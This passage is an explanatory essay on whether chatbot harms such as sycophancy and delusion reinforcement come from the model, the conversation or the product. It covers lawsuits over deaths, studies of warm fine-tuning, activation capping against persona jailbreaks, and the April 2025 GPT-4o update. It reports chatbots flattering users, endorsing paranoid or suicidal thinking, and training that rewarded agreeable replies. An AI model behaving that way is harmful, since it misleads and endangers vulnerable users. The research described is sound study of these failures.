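# Aligned models and aligned interactions: can multi-turn experiments tell them apart?

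## Models, conversations and the cases that raised the question

A chatbot is a product that lets a person exchange written messages with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers call such a model aligned when it behaves as its developers and users intend, without harming anyone. In many alignment tests, a tester sends the model a single question, and a person or another program scores the reply. Real conversations can run to thousands of messages, and in 2025 and 2026 families, former users and several US states blamed long conversations for delusions and deaths. Researchers can use multi-turn experiments, which test a model over many messages, to find out whether such a failure comes from the model, from the way the model and user affect each other, or from the product around them.

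### How a chatbot conversation works

Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. To write a reply, the software feeds the model the conversation so far, and the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can give different replies to the same text.

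The weights keep no record of the conversation. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and the default set-up in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has the developer send the full history with every request. Developers can write the model's earlier replies in that history themselves, so an experimenter can have a model continue a conversation it never had.

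How much history a model can use depends on its context window, the maximum length of text it can take in at once. The original ChatGPT had room for about 3,000 words (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*), while some current models take more than a million tokens. Several products also carry details over from one conversation to the next. Models use the facts in this history and also adapt to its patterns, so a long conversation that has gone in one direction makes the next reply more likely to go the same way.

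A little notation makes the loop easier to follow. Let uₜ be the user's t-th message and aₜ the model's reply to it. A turn is one message by either side, so u₁ and a₁ make two turns. The conversation history before the t-th reply is

hₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

and the conversation advances in two steps:

aₜ ~ M(s, hₜ)

uₜ₊₁ ~ P(hₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from". M is the model with its fixed weights. The letter s stands for the product settings, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), stored memories and any filter on the replies. P is the person, including everything they bring from outside the chat, such as beliefs, illness or a week without sleep. Each reply becomes part of the history for the next turn.

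M stays the same from the first message to the two-hundredth, but the replies may differ greatly because hₜ has changed. Chance also has lasting effects, because if a sampled reply happens to agree with a strange idea, the agreement stays in the history and the user has read it.

Models sample their replies, so a transcript that became known because it went badly is a poor guide to how often the model would do the same again. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 589 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported psychological harm, and scored the new replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusion-linked behaviour in 50.3% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. The researchers had expected a gap, since they had picked conversations for their harmful content. The comparison is imperfect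 because about a third of the original replies came from other or unidentified models, and the rerun used at most 20 messages of each conversation.

### Aligned replies, aligned models, aligned conversations

"Aligned" means something different for each of these. A reply is aligned if it is accurate and serves the user's interests given the history before it, so the same reply can be aligned in one conversation but not in another. Someone who asks for help with a farewell letter to colleagues may be changing jobs, but the request reads differently if they wrote an hour earlier that they didn't want to live. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with requests like this, which look ordinary alone but change meaning after earlier signs of distress.

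A model is aligned to the extent that its replies are aligned across the conversation histories it is likely to encounter. Alignment in this sense is a rate, and the measured rate depends on which histories the tester includes. For example, a model that scores perfectly on opening messages may do badly after two hundred messages.

For a conversation, the standard applies to the whole exchange. Anthropic has a workable test, which counts a person as "disempowered" if talking with its model Claude makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from those they really hold, or leads them to act in ways that don't match their values. A conversation can fail this test even if each reply looks acceptable on its own, because forty mildly encouraging answers may together have a large effect on someone. It can also pass despite a bad reply if the user laughs that reply off. Training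 can widen the gap between the quality of single replies and that of the whole conversation. *InterMT* (2025) notes that a model trained on human preferences may learn to earn rewards for single turns at the expense of the conversation as a whole.

Other fields use "alignment" differently, which can cause confusion. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a study of dialogue, uses it to mean the degree to which two speakers converge from one turn to the next. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) calls an interaction aligned when the user and chatbot share a personality type or an opinion. A chatbot that adopted a user's delusion would be well aligned in both senses but badly misaligned in the sense used here.

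### Where a cause can lie

A model-level cause lies in the trained weights, so replacing the model changes the behaviour even when everything else stays fixed. Suppose two models receive the same opening message from a user, who says the neighbours are sending signals through the radiator. One model asks how the user has been sleeping and suggests talking to a doctor, while the other offers to help decode the signals. Only the weights differ, so the difference between the replies is a model-level effect.

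An interaction-level cause lies in how the user and the model affect each other over successive turns. For example, a user with a half-formed idea about gravity might ask whether it is interesting. The model says yes and asks for more. The user takes the question for expert interest and returns with a bolder version, and the model, whose history now contains a serious discussion of the theory, treats it as established. A hundred messages later, the user is ready to quit their job to pursue it. With a more sceptical user, the same model might have let the matter drop after three messages. Researchers call this kind of escalation a delusional spiral, which *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally defines as a conversation in which the user's confidence in a false hypothesis rises from round to round. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore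 and colleagues (2026) also report that a statistical model with influence in both directions fits real chat logs better than one driven mainly by the user.

A system-level cause lies in the product around the model. For example, a memory feature might save a note that the user has made a scientific breakthrough and insert it into every new chat. Without the note, the same model would have answered soberly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists other parts of the product, including automatic classifiers that block unsafe replies and reminders to take a break during long sessions. In 2026 the company added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI reported that safe responses then improved by 39% in tests with suicide and self-harm scenarios spread over several conversations.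 The company had also trained the model to make better use of such context, so the gain may reflect both system-level and model-level changes.

The categories can overlap even in one reply. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT may give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's own rules. Another model with the same history might have given the number again, and if so, the weights made a difference. The same model did give the number when the history was short, so the history made a difference too. Both can be true, so a claim about "the cause" needs to specify what is being compared.

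### Sycophancy and delusion reinforcement

Most of the research concerns two behaviours, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Following earlier work, Nicholls and colleagues distinguish open praise from a quieter mirroring of the user's view of the world, and the two do not always occur together. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly against the evidence, and a reply reinforces it by treating it as true or adding to it.

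The same reply is often sycophantic and reinforces a delusion. When Anthropic looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism. But praising a weak poem is sycophantic without reinforcing any delusion, and a model can add a new enemy to a frightened user's list without flattering anyone. Removing sycophancy therefore won't necessarily stop a model from reinforcing delusions. Moore and colleagues accordingly score the two separately in *DelusionEval*, where telling users that their ideas have grand significance counts as sycophancy and endorsing a delusion has its own category.

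### The reported cases

The press uses the term "AI psychosis". Nicholls and colleagues prefer "AI-associated delusions" because the people involved typically have delusions, often grandiose ones, without the hallucinations or disordered thought of a primary psychotic illness.

In one of the best-known cases, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Videos he posted show ChatGPT assuring him that he was not mentally ill and agreeing that people were conspiring against him, according to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*. The public chats contain no discussion of the killing, and his mother's estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. In another suit, the mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2025, alleges that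 ChatGPT gradually went from being a useful tool for him to a confidant and finally a "suicide coach", as CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* covers a suit over the death of Christian Faith Madison, whose family alleges that GPT-4o affirmed religious delusions, and another against Google over its chatbot Gemini.

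The people in these cases had different psychiatric histories. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions already had bipolar disorder. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Habib, who died in Lebanon in April 2026, had no history of mental illness, according to his family.

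In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The company answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states point to M and s. They blame a design that makes the chatbot agreeable and so leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), which adds that no court has established the allegations. OpenAI has pointed to P. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued, the company replied that, if anything could be called a cause, it was at least in part his own "misuse" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

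The cases cannot settle that dispute. Nobody knows what would have happened to the same person with another chatbot or with none. A very long chat may also be a symptom rather than a cause, since someone sliding into mania sleeps less and writes more. Outsiders cannot test the product these users had, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026 (City News Service, *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*).

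Collecting more cases helps only in part. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through an online form. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. A psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 32.4% of all reports. That share is probably too low, because the form for relatives and others did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Diagnoses appeared in 8.9% of their reports, compared with 54.7% of reports by people writing about themselves. The researchers do not claim to show prevalence or causation, because everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, nobody checked the accounts, and there was no comparison group.

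Their dates fit several explanations that are hard to separate. Most of the 86 reports that give a start date for the harm place it between April and September 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which would be a model-level explanation. ChatGPT gained memory across chats the same month, which would be a system-level one. Morrin and colleagues add that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The form also opened in August 2025, when events of that spring and summer were still fresh in people's memories.

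Full chat logs show what each side wrote, but they have a similar weakness. In the largest such study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, and the rest were too few to compare models.

### How common the problem is

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, cites a figure of 800 million weekly users from OpenAI's chief executive, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people a week.

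False positives can easily distort estimates of something so rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and that a detector finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection has to tolerate false positives and that its estimates may change materially as its methods change.

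Anthropic's closest equivalent comes from about 1.5 million Claude conversations in one week of December 2025, of which roughly 1 in 1,300, or 0.08%, showed severe "reality distortion potential". The underlying paper, *Who's in Charge?*, puts severe forms of disempowerment potential at fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The 0.08% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% largely by coincidence, since the companies measured different things, and neither measured confirmed harm. OpenAI counted users whose messages showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations of a kind that could distort beliefs. Anthropic's "severe" category includes a case in which Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats, which is a bad reply but doesn't mean the user is deluded.

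It is also hard to establish whether chatbots cause delusions. Delusions occur in the general population, so some of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots will have them. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that it is not yet possible to tell which cases chatbots caused, which they made worse, and which merely coincided with their use.

### What an experiment could decide

Unlike the cases, an experiment can change one part of the loop and hold the others fixed. If a failure comes from the model, changing M while holding s and hₜ fixed should change the rate at which delusions are reinforced. Equal rates would be evidence against this explanation for the models and histories tested, although the experiment would miss a flaw shared by all the models. If the product is responsible, changing s while holding M and hₜ fixed should change the outcome. A claim about the interaction is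 harder to specify because it concerns the loop itself. If it is right, a conversation with a user who reacts to the replies should end differently from one in which the experimenter fixed the user's messages in advance, with the same model and settings. If the two conversations go equally wrong, mutual influence is not needed to explain the failure.

No experiment can show whether Soelberg would have killed his mother had he used another chatbot, or how a court should divide responsibility between a company and a user. There may not even be a fixed share of the harm to assign to the model, if its effect depends on who is writing to it. But for a given kind of user and conversation, an experiment can measure how much, if at all, changing the model, the product or the exchange with the user changes what happens.

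## The view that misbehaviour is a property of the model

One view is that the trained model is entirely at fault when it misbehaves. Its weights produce the reply, even when a user provokes a bad one or a product adds text to the model's input. Proponents of this view must explain why the same model behaves well in short chats. Their explanation uses the idea of a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions.

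### The argument from dispositions

The model M is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for replies. It covers every history that fits in the context window, most of which nobody will ever write. Suppose that after one particular history of two hundred messages, M gives a 60% probability to replies that endorse the user's delusion. That was already true when training ended, just as a wine glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Because the long conversation creates the conditions for these replies without changing the weights, it exposes a fault that the model already had.

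On this view, a good enough model would prevent the failure without any change in its users. Suppose a model's chance of giving a bad reply never exceeds ε, whatever the conversation history. The chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with T replies is then at most T × ε. If ε is one in 100,000 and the conversation has 200 replies, that limit is 0.2%. It holds for every user, including one who reacts to each reply and keeps pushing, because no history can raise the chance of a bad reply above ε. No developer can guarantee such an ε today.

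The same goes for forty mildly encouraging answers that are harmful only together, since a good model would take the first thirty-nine into account before writing the fortieth.

The first half of this argument is true almost by definition. The second half, that some other model would answer the same history well, could be false, but some evidence supports it. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same delusional history and found that the safer ones intervened more as it grew longer. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran live simulations for *Lost in Delusion* and found that the choice of model predicted safety failures better than anything else they varied. But finished models differ in size, data and training all at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. To find that out, researchers need to change one thing about a single model.

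### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the tone of replies in ChatGPT conversations. They started with about 100,000 conversations that users had shared, filtered out unsuitable content, and sampled equally from six types of request, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

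They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies, continuing the models' training on this smaller set of examples. The models ranged from Llama-8b, with 8 billion weights, to GPT-4o. After two passes through the data, the researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and they checked its marks against human ones.

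The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points after accounting for differences between models and tasks.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points, and when the user expressed deference to the model, it narrowed to 5.24. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The training changed the models' answers to some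 messages much more than to others. This pattern, known as a statistical interaction, fits the argument from dispositions well.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the damage came from the warm style and not from retraining itself. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only to 6.99 points.

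This is good evidence for a model-level cause, because only the weights differed between the models the researchers compared. It is weaker evidence about long conversations, because each test was a single message. Product settings can also produce the same trade-off without any training. When the researchers used the system prompt to tell models to be warm, accuracy fell too, although by a smaller amount and less consistently. When users expressed wrong beliefs, the drop reached 14 points in one model.

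It is less clear why ordinary training would make models sycophantic. A common explanation is that developers often train models on human judgements of which of two replies is better, and people prefer replies that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in three collections of such judgements. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

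They also tested a second route, in which a language model grades the replies during training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy, and trained a small Llama model with grading criteria that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised it by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, without further training. The two figures come from different set-ups, so we can't use them to tell whether training or context matters more. But they make it hard to argue that sycophancy comes from training alone, unless every response to context also counts as a product of training, as the argument from dispositions implies.

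### The assistant axis

Other researchers examine the model's internal state during a conversation. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on this text, so researchers can track how they change from one message to the next.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used activations to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character, the helpful assistant that developers train it to play. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built their measure in four steps:

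1. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a prophet, and had the model answer 240 questions under each instruction. That makes 1,200 answers per role.
2. A second language model judged whether each answer really expressed the role, and the researchers dropped roles with too few successful answers.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave each role its own list of numbers, or vector. They did the same for the model answering as its normal self.
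4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the normal one. The result is a direction in the space of activations, the assistant axis.

A model's position on the axis measures how assistant-like its current activations are. The researchers tracked this position in conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other language models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to their normal position in conversations about code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

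The model's position in each reply depends mainly on what the user has just written, although the word "drift" suggests that something builds up inside the model. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position on its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The dependence on the latest message fits the picture of a model as a fixed rule. The earlier conversation still has an indirect effect, because the model's first thirteen replies often make the user's fourteenth message more intense than the first.

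Models also tend to give more harmful answers the further they are from the assistant. Lu and colleagues put the models into various roles and then asked harmful questions. The correlation between how far a role moved a model from its normal position and how often the model gave a harmful answer was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The type of role also matters, since "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

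To test whether the position itself affects behaviour, the researchers stopped models from moving too far, a method they call activation capping. Let x be the activations at one layer, v the axis (scaled to length one) and τ the lowest position allowed. The position of x is ⟨x, v⟩, the extent to which x points along v. At every token, the method replaces x with

x − v · min(⟨x, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the position is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and the method changes nothing. If, for example, τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3v and the position becomes 5. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their earlier data and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

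Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards by giving it a harmful persona. It did not lower scores on four tests of general ability. The researchers also replayed the user messages from a few conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user who thought they were discovering a conscious AI mentioned that their family was worried. The ordinary Qwen told the user that they weren't losing touch with reality, but the capped version gave measured answers. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped Llama recognised that the user was in serious distress.

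A capped model is effectively a different model, so if its replies to the same messages change, that is a model-level effect. But the 60% figure comes from deliberate attacks, and the evidence on vulnerable users is a few chosen examples. The users in the replays also couldn't react to the new replies. A real person might have calmed down or pushed harder when the model stopped agreeing. And capping might work whatever caused the misbehaviour, so its success doesn't necessarily identify the cause.

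*ContextEcho* (2026) later tested a larger set of models, 23 from 10 organisations, in long coding sessions and found drift in many of them. Some drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Models had stayed stable on coding in the 15-turn conversations, so the result suggests that short tests can miss drift even on ordinary tasks. The wide differences between models in the same kind of session also favour a model-level explanation.

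Internal changes to a model also affect its sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) moved a Gemma model's sycophancy rate between 63% and 82% by adding a vector to its activations, a technique called steering. In a Llama model, steering changed sycophancy about opinions by 59 points and about facts by 22, but a vector built for one kind worked much less well on the other. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for general personas nearly as well as with vectors built specifically for sycophancy.

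Such directions can fail to predict behaviour on new data, though. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, searched for one that would predict when a model drops a correct answer under pressure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their direction seemed to reach 0.81 in a Qwen model. On questions they had not used to find it, the best score was only 0.58, below the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance. Both models were very small, and they looked at only one point in the computation, so the result doesn't contradict the work on the assistant axis, where changing the activations did change behaviour. But it is a reason to distrust any direction that researchers have tested only on the data they used to find it.

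### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Laboratory experiments use smaller models than the ones most people use, and they simulate the users. OpenAI unintentionally ran something like an experiment without these limits for a few days in 2025, when it changed the model behind ChatGPT while its roughly 500 million weekly users stayed largely the same.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took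 about a day.

OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

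The timing is strong evidence that a new model can make a chatbot more sycophantic, because hundreds of millions of people would not all start inviting flattery on the same day. Before the release, OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on some of its users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version the company later released and were more likely to return to it daily. If the company assigned users to versions at random, as is usual in such tests, the version caused the difference. That is a model-level effect on what users do, and more frequent use gives any interaction-level process more opportunity to work.

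The episode is weaker evidence about delusions. Nobody has published a sycophancy rate for the days before, during and after the update, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The evidence for a change is mostly complaints, which spread easily once a few examples become famous. The update also combined several changes, including work on memory. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Because OpenAI changed the system prompt before it restored the old model, any improvement early that week could have come from either change.

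Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, which makes it a flawed baseline for comparison. The company's leaders had received puzzling emails in March, before the April update, from users who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and people continued to have crises through the summer. The withdrawn version was in use for only a few days, too short a time to explain delusions that developed over months. The April update therefore shows that training can change how much a chatbot flatters its users, but not how many of the reported cases a better model would have prevented.

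### An objection about prediction

Critics can accept all of this evidence and still find the view unhelpful. If a model is a rule that covers every conversation history, then everything it does reflects a disposition of the model, and no observation could count against the claim that misbehaviour is a property of the model. The difference between model-level and interaction-level causes may even seem to disappear. Knowing that a model has a disposition is also of little use to someone deciding whether it is safe to release if no ordinary test brings that disposition out.

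The number of possible histories makes this a practical problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of only 100 tokens, so testers can try almost none of them. The warm models in the Oxford experiments did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. OpenAI's evaluations of the April update also looked good. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems than GPT-4o, which it replaced as the default in August 2025. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

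Defenders of the view can reply that these examples show that the tests were bad. The warm models already made more errors on plain factual questions, and adding one sentence about sadness made the gap much wider. OpenAI missed its update's sycophancy partly because it had not checked for it, although Anthropic had developed such a check in 2022. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, the large gap between models appeared when users were delusional and vanished when they were only distressed. A tester who simulated only distressed users would have missed this difference between the models, though it would still have existed.

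Average scores can hide dispositions too. Aamir and Bin Adil asked two small models factual questions and challenged their answers with scripted objections. Overall, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one at almost the same rate, 41.8% for Qwen and 43.1% for Llama. But a plain "Are you sure?" changed Qwen's answer 49.7% of the time and Llama's 37.8%, while an emotional appeal changed Qwen's 37.7% of the time and Llama's 52.4%. A tester who tried only one of these objections would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model gives in more easily. The disposition is still useful, because a tester who knows both results can predict which kind of pressure will work better on each model.

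The reply works for histories that testers can think of in advance, but it isn't enough to predict harm in actual use. Let ε(h) be the chance of a bad response after history h, and p(h) the share of all responses that follow that history. The overall rate of bad responses is then the sum of p(h) × ε(h) over all histories. For given product settings, the weights alone determine ε(h), but p(h) depends on what users write, which depends partly on the responses they have already had. A developer could ignore p(h) only if ε(h) were tiny for every history, and no current test can establish that. Until one can, testers need to know which histories people and models actually produce together.

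## The view that misbehaviour arises in the interaction

Proponents of the rival view accept that the model's weights produce every reply, but they argue that the harm builds up over a conversation in which the person and the model each change what the other writes next. The argument has psychological, mathematical and methodological versions, and "interaction" does not have the same meaning in all of them.

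### Bidirectional belief amplification

The psychological version comes from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*. In a *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Two of them work in British mental health clinics, where they have seen something similar in patients with emerging psychosis or mania who used chatbots. They argue that neither chatbot tendencies nor human biases would produce the risk without the other.

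On the chatbot's side, they list sycophancy, role play (adapting to the character and style the conversation suggests) and behaviour that encourages companionship, such as human-like warmth. On the user's side, they list confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs), motivated reasoning (thinking towards a comforting conclusion) and anthropomorphism (attributing feelings and intentions to a machine).

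Suppose a user writes that colleagues went to lunch without them and asks if this was deliberate. A sycophantic chatbot says that it does sound deliberate. Confirmation bias leads the user to give this answer more weight than one that questioned their suspicion, and the fluent, confident wording makes it seem like an informed outside opinion. The user replies with more suspicion, and the model adapts to this reply, which is now part of the conversation history. If the user has also come to see the chatbot as a friend, they have less reason to doubt it and may spend less time with people who would disagree.

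Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in some people than in others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, and so lose chances to check their beliefs with other people. The chatbot's sycophancy also comes partly from human biases, which enter the loop before any conversation begins, through training ratings that favour agreement.

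To show that such a loop is possible, the researchers ran 300 conversations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user with a set degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation opened with the missed lunch and lasted 10 turns. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

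Paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, after adjusting for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each side's own earlier paranoia.

The simulation is weak evidence about people. The same model played both the user and the chatbot and rated them both, and language models tend to continue a text in the tone it already has. Dohnány and colleagues also wrote the chatbot's personas to imitate how a chatbot might respond after long use, so the simulation assumes some of the drift that the theory is meant to explain. They acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking and that much of their proposal is speculative.

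Mehta and colleagues also describe a simpler explanation, that the user's delusions might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. The mutual influence that Mehta and colleagues measured in real chat logs is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

### A spiral without biased users

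The psychological theory relies on human bias, so one might hope that a careful thinker would be safe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues tested this idea with a mathematical model. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their mind by exactly the amount that the evidence warrants, given what they assume about its source. The user wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

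1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, each of which is either alarming or reassuring.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion they have just stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
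4. The user updates their belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe, so each fact is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, the probabilities would be the other way round. By Bayes' rule, an alarming fact multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and a reassuring fact divides them by 1.5.

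Suppose the user starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and happens to voice a worry. A flattering chatbot responds with an alarming fact, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a belief of 60%. The user is now more likely to voice the worry again. A second alarming fact raises the belief to 69% and a third to 77%. Once the user has heard twelve more alarming facts than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1, and the user is over 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

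The loop becomes visible in the chance that the next fact is alarming. If b is the user's current belief that vaccines are dangerous, this chance is

π × b + (1 − π) × 2/5

With an impartial chatbot, π is zero and the chance stays at 40% whatever the user believes. Most users then move towards the truth, and the probability that a user ever becomes 99% certain of the falsehood is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. If π is 0.8, the chance is 48% for an undecided user, 80% for one who is already 90% convinced, and 16% for one who is 90% sure that vaccines are safe. The evidence users receive then depends on what they already believe, and they are unaware of this.

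The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. Catastrophic spirals became more common as π rose. Even when π was 0.1, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When π was 1, half of the users ended up certain of the falsehood, while the other half became just as certain of the truth on no better evidence.

For comparison, the researchers built a chatbot that departed from honest replies just as often but made random claims regardless of what the user had said. It also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero. Unreliable information therefore does more damage when it follows the user's opinion, and the loop causes that difference.

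### Truthful chatbots and suspicious users

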